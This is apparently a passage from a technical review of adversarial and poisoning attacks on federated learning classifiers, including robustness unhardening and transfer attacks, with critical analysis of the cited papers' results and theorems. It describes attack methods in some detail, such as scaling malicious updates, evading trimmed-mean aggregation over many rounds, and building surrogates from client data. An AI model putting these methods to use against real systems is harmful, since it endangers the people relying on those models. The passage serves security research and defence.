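Some attackers use adversarial examples to corrupt the training itself. Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, tested this on classifiers that identify how a radio signal carries its information, for example by varying its phase or frequency. Ten devices jointly trained a classifier on ten types of signal. In each round after round 25, three of them used the current global model to compute a one-step perturbation for every signal they held.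 They trained on the perturbed signals with the correct labels and sent in their updates without scaling them up.

Despite the paper's title, this is poisoning, because the attackers change the model, which then misclassifies the victims' ordinary signals. The attack harmed the model more than random noise or label flipping did. The paper also reports that a single device with a weaker perturbation can do noticeable damage. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023), poisoning with PGD reduced accuracy by up to 34% more than label flipping and up to 8% more than the one-step attack. The follow-up also proposes a defence that removed almost all of the damage when the devices' data were IID, and much of it when they were not.

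Wang and colleagues argue that their method is hard to detect because a server that asked the devices for samples of their data would see nothing wrong. This is doubtful for their stronger attack, in which the perturbation had about 65% as much power as the signal (8.1 decibels above the noise, compared with 10 for the signal).

Training on adversarial examples with correct labels, known as adversarial training, is also the standard defence against evasion. Wang and colleagues say they exploit a known side effect of this defence, in which large perturbations make a model fit the altered examples at the expense of ordinary ones. Their attackers altered every signal they trained on, whereas each client in Kim and colleagues' federated experiments altered half of its data.

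In that milder form, adversarial training also reduced the effect of a poisoning attack. Kim and colleagues had 10 of 40 clients scramble the labels of their CIFAR-10 training images. This lowered accuracy on ordinary images for models trained with FedAvg or the personalised method FedEM, but versions of both methods that included adversarial training lost less accuracy. They suggest that these models had learned to cope with abnormal data. The result is presented only as a graph and covers one dataset and one simple attack, so it shows a useful side effect but not a reliable defence against poisoning. Kim and colleagues also caution that the usual robust aggregation rules may not fit personalised methods that combine several component models. Without such rules, a client could still do harm by sending very large random updates.

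### Poisoning that prepares the way for evasion

An attacker can also use poisoning to undo adversarial training, so that evasion becomes easy again. Kim and colleagues call this adversarial robustness unhardening. The attacker wants the global model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so that nobody notices the attack, but to fail on adversarial examples.

If G is the current global model, R the model the attacker wants to put in its place, and 1/γ the attacker's share in the average, the attacker sends

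U = γ(R − G) + G

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in G and 1.2 in R, and 40 clients have equal shares. The attacker sends 40 × 0.2 + 1.0 = 9.0. Late in training, the other clients hardly change the weight, so the average is (39 × 1.0 + 9.0) / 40 = 1.2, the value in R.

For their first test, Kim and colleagues simply gave the attacker a non-robust model to use as R. One attack by one client removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training:

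| Dataset | Robust accuracy with adversarial training | After the attack, plain averaging | After the attack, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.7% | 0.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | 51.6% | 0.1% | 46.5% |
| Fake News | 38.0% | 5.6% | 36.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 80.5% to 85.0% because adversarial training had lowered it. A server that monitored only this accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

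A real attacker would not have a non-robust model ready, so Kim and colleagues show how a few corrupt clients can make one. The clients copy the global model and train the copy among themselves for ten rounds. During the first five, they perturb half of their images and label each perturbed image with the model's wrong answer. The copy soon loses its robustness. Then they train it on unaltered images to restore its ordinary accuracy. This last step works better when more clients take part, because a small group has too little data.

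The trimmed mean largely stops the one-off attack (last column of the table), because a value like 9.0 stands out among values near 1.0. The attackers can respond by moving the model towards R in small steps over many rounds. With 5 of the 40 clients corrupt and the server deleting the top and bottom 5% of values, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.1% after 20 rounds. With 10 corrupt clients and the server deleting 20% at each end, it fell to 12.1%.

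In all four settings for which Kim and colleagues give figures, the attackers outnumbered the values the server deleted at each end, so the figures do not show that the trimmed mean fails when the server sets it correctly. Deleting 5% of 40 values at each end removes two, fewer than the five attackers, and deleting 20% removes eight, fewer than the ten. This is the underestimate that Chen and colleagues warn about. The attackers also made up 12.5% or 25% of the clients, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible in a large phone network, though not in a small consortium.

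The median was much harder to defeat. It failed only when more than half of the clients were corrupt, although smaller groups reduced robustness slightly. However, the server has to examine individual updates to compute it, and the median worked less well when only 15 of the 40 clients had the resources to generate adversarial examples. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues applied the median to the 5 of the network's 21 layers where robust and non-robust models differ most, and the trimmed mean to the rest. This raised robust accuracy from 1.1% to 7.8% with five attackers and from 12.1% to 23.7% with ten, still well below the model's 42.7% without an attack.

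An attacker gains little from unhardening unless the clients use adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy was 0.6% even before any poisoning.

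## How often do the attacks succeed against undefended systems?

An attacker that holds the victim's exact model succeeds almost every time. Results are less predictable for an attacker that has only a similar model or only part of the training data. Published success rates also depend on how each study defines success.

### Attackers that hold a model

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments. They split each dataset into non-IID shares for 40 clients (50 for CIFAR-100) and trained the clients' models with FedAvg, with the personalised method FedEM, and separately on each client's own data. For images they used MobileNetV2, a compact network. Every client then attacked every other client, using ten steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested an outside attacker, which crafted its examples on a separately trained FedAvg model.

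| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Robust accuracy against a participant | Robust accuracy against an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| CelebA | Alone | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 25% |
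| Fake News | FedEM | 76% | 26% | 48% |
| Fake News | Alone | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedEM | 34% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Alone | 29% | 4% | 2% |

Under FedAvg, the participant's examples fooled the other clients practically every time on all four datasets, as expected when all clients have the same model. Access to the exact model gave the participant little advantage on CIFAR-10, where the outsider's examples left the victims with 2% accuracy, compared with 0% for the participant's. It made a clear difference on CelebA and Fake News, where the outsider's examples left them with 13% and 25%.

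Clients that trained alone on CIFAR-10 seem much safer, with a robust accuracy of 33%. But they classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly, and a model that is already wrong 62% of the time leaves an attacker little to spoil. Suppose that a fraction q of a client's inputs are adversarial and the rest are ordinary. Its overall accuracy is then 93(1 − q)% with FedAvg and 38(1 − q) + 33q% if it trained alone. The two are equal at q = 0.625, so training alone gives better overall accuracy only if attackers supply more than five-eighths of the inputs. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide where a single mistake is very costly, as with a stop sign.)

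Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's own data but robust accuracy on altered examples from the attacker's data. A client that has trained alone may misclassify even unaltered images from another client, because it has seen few of that kind. The paper does not give the victims' accuracy on the attacker's unaltered images, so some of the apparent successes against personalised and separately trained models may be ordinary mistakes. This matters less under FedAvg, because all the clients share one model and each serves as both attacker and victim.

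The CIFAR-100 results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that clients face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though Kim and colleagues say it appears there too. Robust accuracy was between 1% and 4% for all three kinds of training, so FedEM and training alone both gave almost no protection. The Fake News results don't fit the trade-off either, because clients that trained alone were both more accurate and more robust than those using FedAvg. Those results also varied widely between clients, with a standard deviation in ordinary accuracy of about 30 percentage points for each kind of training.

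The perturbation budget was larger than is usual for CIFAR-10. A smaller one might have made the attacks on FedEM less successful, but it would probably not have protected the FedAvg clients.

Xiong and colleagues used the more common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and their attacks were at least as successful. They trained clients with FedProx on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, using two network designs and both IID and non-IID data. The attacker crafted examples on its local model with four multi-step attacks related to the fast gradient sign method, each run for 100 steps. Without a defence, robust accuracy was below 1% in all 32 combinations, although the models classified 75.6% to 97.8% of ordinary images correctly.

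FedProx lets the clients' weights differ a little, and these results suggest that such small differences offer no protection. Xiong and colleagues write that the attacks were slightly less effective on non-IID data, but the published figures cannot show this, because every entry for the undefended models is "< 1". They also report that success fell drastically as the attacker's and the victim's weights grew further apart. That is hard to reconcile with success rates above 99% in every setting, unless the clients behind those rates had very similar weights. Xiong and colleagues used 10 or 100 clients and several degrees of non-IID data, but they do not say which of these settings produced the tabulated figures.

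### Attackers that hold only data

An attacker that cannot extract the model has to build a surrogate. Li and colleagues tested their data-only attacker in a system of 100 clients, each holding 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 10 selected in each round. After honest training, the attacker pooled the corrupted clients' images and trained a surrogate on them centrally. It then ran ten steps of PGD on the surrogate, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and gave the altered images to the federated model.

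They measure success by the transfer rate. Let S₁ be the images that the surrogate classifies correctly before any change, and S₂ those that the surrogate misclassifies after the change. Let S₃ and S₄ be the corresponding sets for the federated model. Then

transfer rate = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ S₄| / |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃|

where the bars mean the number of images in a set. Suppose that both models classify 6,000 test images correctly, that the attack fools the surrogate on 5,000 of these, and that 3,000 of the 5,000 also fool the federated model. The transfer rate is 3,000 / 5,000 = 60%.

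This measure avoids the problem with Kim and colleagues' figures because it excludes images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. It also excludes images on which the attack fails against the surrogate, which suits an attacker who can test examples on the surrogate and send only those that work. However, it doesn't show how many usable examples the attacker can make. A surrogate trained on 500 images misclassifies many ordinary images, and the measure excludes all of these.

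An appendix gives exact rates for the basic attack on ResNet50, a 50-layer image network:

| Corrupted clients out of 100 | Images available to the attacker | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 57.7% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 68.9% |

One client's data are almost useless to an attacker, but ten clients' data are enough to fool the federated model more than half the time. According to Li and colleagues, the transfer rate reached about 90% with 20 clients' data, then fell as more data were added and the surrogate came to resemble a fully trained centralised model instead of a federated one. On a smaller network, 20 clients' data gave a transfer rate of only about 50%.

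An attacker with little data can improve the surrogate in two standard ways. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the images, and pretraining starts the surrogate from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Together they raised the attack's success rate for one client from about 3% to 36%, and the rate for two clients to 48%. With seven clients it was about 80%. Li and colleagues then raised the rate further by replacing PGD with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks.

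This last result is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that an attacker can achieve a transfer rate of over 80% with 3% of the clients' data. The paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The experiments section reports that AutoAttack passed 80% with three clients and reached 85% with ten, but the introduction gives 81% with five clients and 85% with seven. The text also says that a single client can achieve more than 40%, a few sentences after giving the figure as 36%. The safest reading is that an attacker needs between three and seven clients to reach 80%, and only with augmentation, pretraining and, for the lowest client counts, a stronger attack. The "3%" in the claim is easy to confuse with the transfer rate of about 3% that one client achieved with the basic attack.

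Attackers may do even worse against a real system. The 100 clients had IID data, so each client's 500 images were a fair sample of the whole collection. One person's photographs would be much less representative training data for a surrogate. Pretraining on ImageNet also helps because it and CIFAR-10 show similar things, such as dogs and trucks. An attacker targeting a bank's fraud model may find no comparable data for pretraining.

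Success seems to depend more on how much data the attacker holds than on how many clients it controls. When Li and colleagues divided the same dataset among only ten clients, one corrupted client achieved a success rate of over 60% and two achieved 90%. One client in ten holds 5,000 images, as many as ten clients in a hundred, and the success rates are similar. One hospital in a consortium of ten may therefore have enough data to attack alone. Among millions of phones, an attacker would need an enormous number of devices to hold a tenth of the data, although a smaller share might be enough if the total amount of data were larger. The experiments did not test this because the total was always 50,000 images.

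Li and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs data that was used to train the federated model. They report that a surrogate trained on other data from the same distribution did worse, and one trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective. This supports their argument that honest participation helps the attacker, but they show the differences only as graphs. An attacker that instead queried the finished model and trained on its outputs did slightly better than their basic attack.

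### An outdated copy of the model

In the same appendix, Li and colleagues tested attacks crafted on outdated copies of the model, such as one a phone might hold. They stopped training when accuracy reached 90%, after about 75 epochs (passes through the data), and crafted adversarial examples on copies saved earlier. The transfer rate was 90.0% with the copy from epoch 20, 91.5% with the one from epoch 40 and 94.7% with the one from epoch 60.

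Even the oldest of these copies worked better than the basic attack did with data from 30 clients, so an attacker that has extracted one early version of the model has little reason to build a surrogate. This is also a reason to doubt that selecting phones only occasionally protects the others. However, the copies all came from the same training run as the target, and an old copy would be less useful against a system that retrains from new random weights.

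The appendix lists the transfer rate for a white-box attack as 91.48%, which cannot be right as labelled. If the attacker and the victim have the same model, every example that fools one also fools the other, so the rate must be 100% by the paper's definition. The figure is identical to the paper's rate for transfer between two centralised models, so it may have been copied from there. The rates for the older copies are plausible without it, but they deserve some caution until another group repeats the test.

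### Are federated models harder to fool than centralised ones?

Li and colleagues conclude that a federated model is more robust than a centralised one when the two are equally accurate on ordinary images. They stopped training each model when it reached a set accuracy, which was 90% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Otherwise, the centralised model would usually be more accurate, and it would be unclear whether the training method or the accuracy caused any difference in robustness.

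For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, results from white-box attacks give the conclusion almost no support. Neither the federated model nor the centralised one offered any useful resistance. Robust accuracy was 0.05% for the federated model and 0.01% for the centralised one, which is five correct answers compared with one on the 10,000 test images. When Li and colleagues trained both models fully, the order reversed, with 0.02% for the federated model and 0.40% for the centralised one.

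Other experiments support the claim more strongly. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 3.7% with federated training and 1.2% with centralised training when the models were equally accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet200, which has larger photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 13.4% and 3.7% against an attack with a budget of 2/255. In both cases the federated model was also more robust after full training, so the result does not depend on stopping early. But a model that fails on more than 86% of altered images is still easy to attack, and a stronger attack than ten-step PGD might reduce the difference.

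Comparing the models at equal accuracy is scientifically fair, but it does not show which system an operator should choose, because it matches a partly trained centralised model with a federated model that is close to its best. An operator with all the data in one place would not stop at 90% accuracy when further training gives 95%.

Transfer attacks give a clearer answer, because Li and colleagues tried every combination of federated and centralised models as surrogate and target:

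| Network and dataset | Surrogate | Transfer rate to a centralised target | Transfer rate to a federated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | centralised | 91.48% | 71.94% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | federated | 97.67% | 99.83% |
| Smaller network, CIFAR-10 | centralised | 68.19% | 56.59% |
| Smaller network, CIFAR-10 | federated | 71.84% | 76.32% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | centralised | 83.13% | 54.00% |
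| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | federated | 86.74% | 95.60% |

In all three cases, the federated target is harder to fool when the surrogate is centralised and easier to fool when the surrogate is federated. The federated models therefore resist only examples transferred from models trained differently from themselves, for reasons given in the next section.

An attacker can remove that advantage by training its surrogate in the same way as the target, dividing its pooled images among simulated clients and running FedAvg on its own computer. Li and colleagues found that this helped only slightly when the attacker had data from few clients. With more data, however, the transfer rate kept rising instead of falling after 20 clients, and it reached 99% with all the data. The simulated clients do not need to hold the same images as the real ones, since a different division of the data made no statistically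 significant difference in four repetitions (p = 0.393).

The extra robustness therefore matters most against an attacker who has a centralised surrogate but no copy of the federated model. It does not affect a participant who has extracted the model.

### Medical images

Most of these experiments use small public photographs, and an attacker gains nothing by having them misclassified, but in medicine an attacker has a plausible motive. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, describe a fraudster who alters a scan so that an insurer's classifier finds a tumour and approves a claim. The fraudster submits the scan directly, so the altered pixels reach the model without passing through a camera. They also argue that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs, partly because their textures vary little,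 so small changes in texture can confuse a classifier.

The same group measured success rates in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023). Three clients with non-IID data trained classifiers on brain scans of glioma and meningioma tumours and on lymph node tissue images. Each client took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images per client. In tests with different step sizes, the attack worked well on the attacker's own model and deceived the other clients about 40% to 60% of the time.

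That is much less than the near-total success against FedAvg in Kim and colleagues' experiments, probably because the medical clients did not have identical models. The system limited the size of the clients' weights and added random noise to them, a common way of protecting privacy, so it was not wholly undefended.

The paper's main proposal is a cheaper attack, which exploits the fact that a client sees many versions of the model. During the last ten rounds of training, the attacker computes a gradient for its chosen images on each new global model and uses it to update a stored perturbation, which the researchers call cross-round noise. After training, it adds this perturbation to the images and takes a single step of PGD. The table compares this with ordinary PGD, with success rates averaged over all the clients:

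| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Cross-round noise and one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma scans | 84.1% | 27.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Glioma scans | 61.8% | 51.8% | 63.8% | 70.6% |
| Lymph node tissue | 77.0% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 90.9% |

The new attack did best in every case and took about 0.2 seconds per batch of brain scans, compared with 3.4 seconds for 20 steps of PGD. But the comparison favours it. The budget was 0.05 per pixel and each PGD step was 0.001, so 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.02 from its random starting point, and 40 steps by 0.04. Ordinary PGD therefore could not use its full budget, whereas the new attack's cross-round noise had ten rounds to build up. One PGD step takes roughly 0.2 seconds, so the time reported for the new attack appears to leave out the work done during those rounds. The attacker must also choose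 its images before training ends.

Darzi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. The glioma model misclassified 38% of unaltered scans, and if the choice is only between tumour and no tumour, changing a wrong answer makes it correct. A success rate of 70.6% therefore does not mean that the model misclassified 70.6% of the altered scans. With only 100 test images per client, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

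## Why does an input that fools one client's model fool another's?

If two clients have identical models, an input that fools one also fools the other. Their models may differ, for example because the victim has personalised its model or because the attacker has only a surrogate. The attacker still computes the perturbation from its own model's gradient, and the perturbation works on the victim's model to the extent that both models are sensitive to the same changes in the input.

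### Gradient alignment

The spam filter with the weights 3, −2 and 1 shows what this means. Its owner turned the message (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.6, 0.0), which the filter let through. Suppose that two other clients have filters with different weights, and that both of them also block the original message:

| Filter | Weights | Score before | Score after | Cosine with the attacker's weights |
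|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (3, −2, 1) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1 |
| First victim | (2, −2, 2) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.93 |
| Second victim | (1, 2, −1) | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.22 |

The altered message gets past the first victim's filter, but the second victim's filter now gives it an even higher spam score than before. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle is more than 90 degrees. For the first victim it is (3×2 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (√14 × √12) ≈ 0.93.

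Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general rule. Let g_A and g_V be the gradients of the attacker's and the victim's loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by about δ · g_V. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker's best choice on its own model is δ = ε g_A / ‖g_A‖. Putting this into the victim's loss gives

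increase in the victim's loss ≈ ε (g_A · g_V) / ‖g_A‖ = ε ‖g_V‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the victim's own model would achieve ε ‖g_V‖, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. In a linear filter the gradient points along the weights, which is why the table can use the weights directly.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of its gradient, so the rule changes slightly. The surviving share becomes sign(g_A) · g_V divided by the sum of the absolute values in g_V. The share is 1 for the first victim, because its weights have the same signs as the attacker's, so the attack works as well as one made on the victim's own filter. For the second victim, the share is −0.5.

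An attack's success depends on the length of the victim's gradient and the victim's starting score, as well as on alignment. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the attacker's message still scores 0.15 on the attacker's own filter and fails. The same message scores −0.04 on the first victim's filter, where its starting score was 0.6 instead of 0.9, and gets through. An attacker who sends only inputs that fool its own copy will therefore discard some that would have worked.

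Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, their perturbations tended to be more similar and transfer attacks tended to come closer to the white-box result. Both correlations were statistically significant. Attacks generally transferred better from simpler surrogates, which they had regularised strongly to keep the learned function smooth, even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. A complex surrogate's loss may have local optima that the target's loss lacks, and the attack can get stuck in one of them.

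These were mostly small models, and the formula is a first-order approximation that ignores how the gradient changes as the input is perturbed. In *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fly's visual system, perturbations with a fixed budget transferred between ordinary convolutional networks of the same size 50% of the time, although the mean cosine of the gradients was about −0.08. By the formula, such perturbations should have slightly lowered the target's loss on average. The result comes from three pairs of networks, and the average may include inputs on which the gradients align well. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low mean cosine as proof that clients are safe from each other.

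Alignment helps to explain why colluding clients can do better than one. Suppose a second attacker's filter has the weights (1, −2, 3). Its cosine with the first victim is also 0.93, but the two attackers' weights add up to (4, −4, 4), which points in the same direction as the victim's (2, −2, 2). If the attackers combine their perturbations and scale the result up to the full budget, they do as much damage as if they had the victim's filter. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, attacks on FedEM clients succeeded more often when more attackers pooled their perturbations. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mathematically break down the error of pooled attacks into parts that include the models' vulnerability and diversity.

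### Distance between decision boundaries

A second measure of similarity compares where two models change their answers. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, start from an input x and move in a straight line in a direction d. The distance N_d(f, x) is how far they get before model f changes its answer. The inter-boundary distance between two models is the difference:

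I_d(f₁, f₂, x) = | N_d(f₁, x) − N_d(f₂, x) |

The inter-boundary distance is called adversarial if d points from x towards an adversarial example made on the first model, and legitimate if d points towards the nearest real example of another class.

In the spam example, the attacker moves the message in the direction (−1, 1, −1). It crosses the attacker's boundary after an ℓ2 distance of 0.26 and the first victim's after 0.17, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.09. The message moves 0.35 in total, which is enough to cross both. The second victim's filter has no boundary in that direction, because its score only rises as the message moves that way.

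Tramèr and colleagues found that two models' decision boundaries are usually closer to each other than to the data. For two neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from an image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. An attacker able to move the image by up to 5 could easily cross both. Adversarial training of the second network increased the gap to 0.63, still far too little to stop such an attack.

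Kim and colleagues applied both measures to their federated clients on CIFAR-10, without any defence:

| Training | Adversarial inter-boundary distance | Legitimate inter-boundary distance | Gradient misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FedEM | 4.48 | 6.82 | 0.78 |
| Alone | 24.0 | 24.2 | 1.31 |

Lower numbers in the last column mean better alignment, so the figures are not cosines, which would be 1 for identical models. All three measures rank the training methods in the same order as robust accuracy did. This agreement covers only three methods on one dataset, and clients vary widely around the averages. For example, the adversarial distance for FedEM has a standard deviation of 4.81.

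The decision boundaries of FedEM clients' models were closer together in adversarial directions than in legitimate ones. The personalised models therefore differed less in how they responded to an attack than in how they separated ordinary images, perhaps because each is a mixture of the same three components.

Clients that trained alone misclassified 67% of the altered images, even though the distance between the attacker's and victim's boundaries was 24.0 and the attacker's budget was only 4.5. Where the attack works on the attacker's own model, that model's boundary is at most 4.5 away, so a victim's boundary 24 from there should be far out of reach. The mismatch probably arises because the inter-boundary distance covers only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, whereas robust accuracy covers all images. This supports the suspicion that many apparent successes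 against separately trained clients were images that the victim would have got wrong anyway.

### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Neither measure explains why models with different weights should have similar gradients or boundaries. Part of the answer is that an attacker has many directions to choose from. Suppose that a fraction α of the loss increase from a full step along the gradient is enough to cause a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² directions, all at right angles to each other, then raise the loss enough, though there can't be more of them than there are input values. If a fifth of the increase is enough, there are up to 25. A larger budget makes the necessary fraction smaller, which gives the attacker more directions and a better chance that one of them also works on the victim's model.

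Their experiments on handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, support this. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 such directions fooled the source network, and 25 of those also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were only 15 and 2, although random mixtures of these directions still fooled the target 63% of the time.

The data also partly explains why these inputs transfer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, shifting an input along the line between the average examples of the two classes can fool any accurate linear classifier. This shift depends only on the data, so clients with similar data would share the weakness even if they never exchanged an update. In experiments, the same shift could also fool more complex models.

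But accurate, fragile models do not always share their weaknesses. The same researchers built a variant of the digits dataset on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though both were vulnerable to direct attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on the input generally transfer, while the transfer of attacks on a model's internal representations depends on how similar the models are internally. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), however, simple attacks transferred only weakly between ordinary classifiers. They transferred better between adversarially trained ones, which were sensitive in similar regions of the input even when their architectures differed.

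### How federated training changes transfer

To find which features of federated training affect transfer, Li and colleagues varied one at a time, trained a federated model, and attacked it with examples made on a centrally trained surrogate. The table gives Spearman correlations between each feature and the transfer rate. These correlations run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

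| Feature that increases | ResNet50 | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the dataset | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Similarity of the clients' data (Dirichlet parameter) | 0.59 | 0.07 (p = 0.76) |
| Maximum number of classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Maximum number of classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Inequality in how much data clients hold | −0.44 (p = 0.05) | 0.05 (p = 0.84) |
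| Updates averaged per round, surrogate trained on all data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Updates averaged per round, surrogate trained on 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

Transfer fell when the dataset was split among more clients and when the server averaged more updates per round. It also mostly fell when the clients' data became less alike, but on the smaller network only one of the three measures of unlike data, the limit on classes per client, had a detectable effect. The effect of the number of clients is hard to interpret because the dataset stayed the same size, so adding clients left each with fewer images.

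Li and colleagues advise operators to select more clients per round because averaging seems to make the federated model more robust to these attacks. Averaging more updates may make the federated model less similar to a centrally trained surrogate, but it does not protect against a participant who has extracted the federated model itself.

It is also uncertain whether averaging causes the decline. The experiments showed the same decline when the server used other aggregation rules, including Krum, which in its basic form selects one update instead of averaging. Having more updates to choose from may matter in some other way, or the Krum variant tested may have averaged several selected updates.

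### A lower bound that does not fit the measurements

To explain these results, Li and colleagues offer a theorem about R, the cosine between the gradients of a centralised and a federated model. They assume that each model's input gradient points along its weights, as in the spam filters, so that R is also the cosine between the two models' weights. They then state that

expected R ≥ 2μ(γ + T − 1)‖θ*‖² / (4κ(B + C) + μ²γκD₁)

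B = Σ p_k²σ_k² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G²

C = 4E²G² / K

The quantities that matter most here are these:

- Γ measures how non-IID the clients' data are.
- K is the number of clients whose updates the server averages.
- E is the number of training steps each client takes between two rounds of averaging.
- T is the total number of training steps.

The best centralised weights are θ*, and D₁ is the expected squared distance from them after one step. G bounds the size of the gradients, σ_k measures the noise in client k's gradients, and p_k is that client's weight in the average. The remaining constants, L, μ, κ and γ, mainly describe the curvature of the loss.

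They argue that less similar data increase Γ, which increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so transfer should fall. They compare federated with centralised training in the same way: setting E and K to 1 gives a higher bound for the centralised model, which they take as support for their finding that attacks from a centralised surrogate transfer better to a centralised target. (For E = 1 and K > 1, the formula in fact gives the federated model the higher bound.)

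A lower bound on the cosine guarantees only a minimum amount of transfer, so a smaller bound does not mean that less transfer occurs. For example, if one cosine is at least 0.2 and another is at least 0.4, the first could be 0.9 and the second 0.5.

Even on this reading, the bound moves in the wrong direction when the server averages more clients. With E = 5 and G = 1, C is 100/K, so raising K from 10 to 50 lowers C from 10 to 2, which shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. By Li and colleagues' reasoning about Γ, averaging more updates should therefore increase transfer, but in their experiments it decreased transfer on both networks.

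A more basic problem is that the bound grows in proportion to T without limit, so after enough training it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a cosine. The error comes from a step in the proof which states that the federated model's excess loss over the optimum is at least ‖θ′‖ × ‖θ*‖, the product of the lengths of the two models' weight vectors. As the federated weights θ′ approach θ*, the excess loss goes to zero but the product does not. The proof also assumes that the loss is quadratic in the weights, whereas the experiments used deep networks. The theorem therefore does not explain the correlations, though they may well be right.

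For the effect of averaging, they rely on a second theorem, which breaks down the expected squared error of an average of n models on adversarial inputs:

error = bias² + variance / n

If the squared bias is 0.3 and the variance is 0.2, a single model has an error of 0.5 and an average of ten has an error of 0.32. This calculation assumes that the models are independent and that their outputs are averaged. FedAvg averages weights instead, and its clients' models are not independent because they start each round from the same weights. The theorem also assumes that the adversarial inputs stay fixed as the number of models changes, so it does not cover an attacker who has the averaged model and crafts new inputs against it.

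### An upper bound from the clients' labels

Xiong and colleagues compare two clients directly, which is closer to the situation of an internal attacker. They ask how much the loss of an adversarial example x′ can differ between the attacker's model and the victim's. If the difference is small and the loss is high on the attacker's model, it must also be high on the victim's, so the attack probably transfers.

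Their argument has three steps:

1. The gap in loss is at most ι‖w_A − w_V‖, where w_A and w_V are the two clients' weights and ι limits how quickly the loss can change with the weights.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global weights, so the distance between them is zero. Each local step can then push them apart, because a client with more examples of one class follows that class's gradient more.
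3. Each step also multiplies the existing distance by at most b = 1 − ημ + ηγ. Here η is the learning rate, μ the strength of FedProx's pull towards the global weights, and γ limits how quickly the gradient changes.

Adding up the m steps of a round gives

|loss_A(x′) − loss_V(x′)| ≤ ιη · Σ_c |p_A(c) − p_V(c)| · Σ_l bˡ G_l

where p_A(c) and p_V(c) are the shares of class c in the clients' data, G_l is the largest gradient l steps before the last one, and l runs from 0 to m − 1.

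The formula in Xiong and colleagues' theorem differs from this in two ways. It adds the label term to the gradient term, although their proof gives a product. It also sums the differences in class shares without taking absolute values, which always gives zero. Suppose 70% of the attacker's images show cats and 30% show dogs, while the victim has 40% and 60%. The signed differences, 0.3 and −0.3, add up to 0, whereas the absolute differences add up to 0.6. The experiments use absolute differences, so the theorem was presumably meant to use them too.

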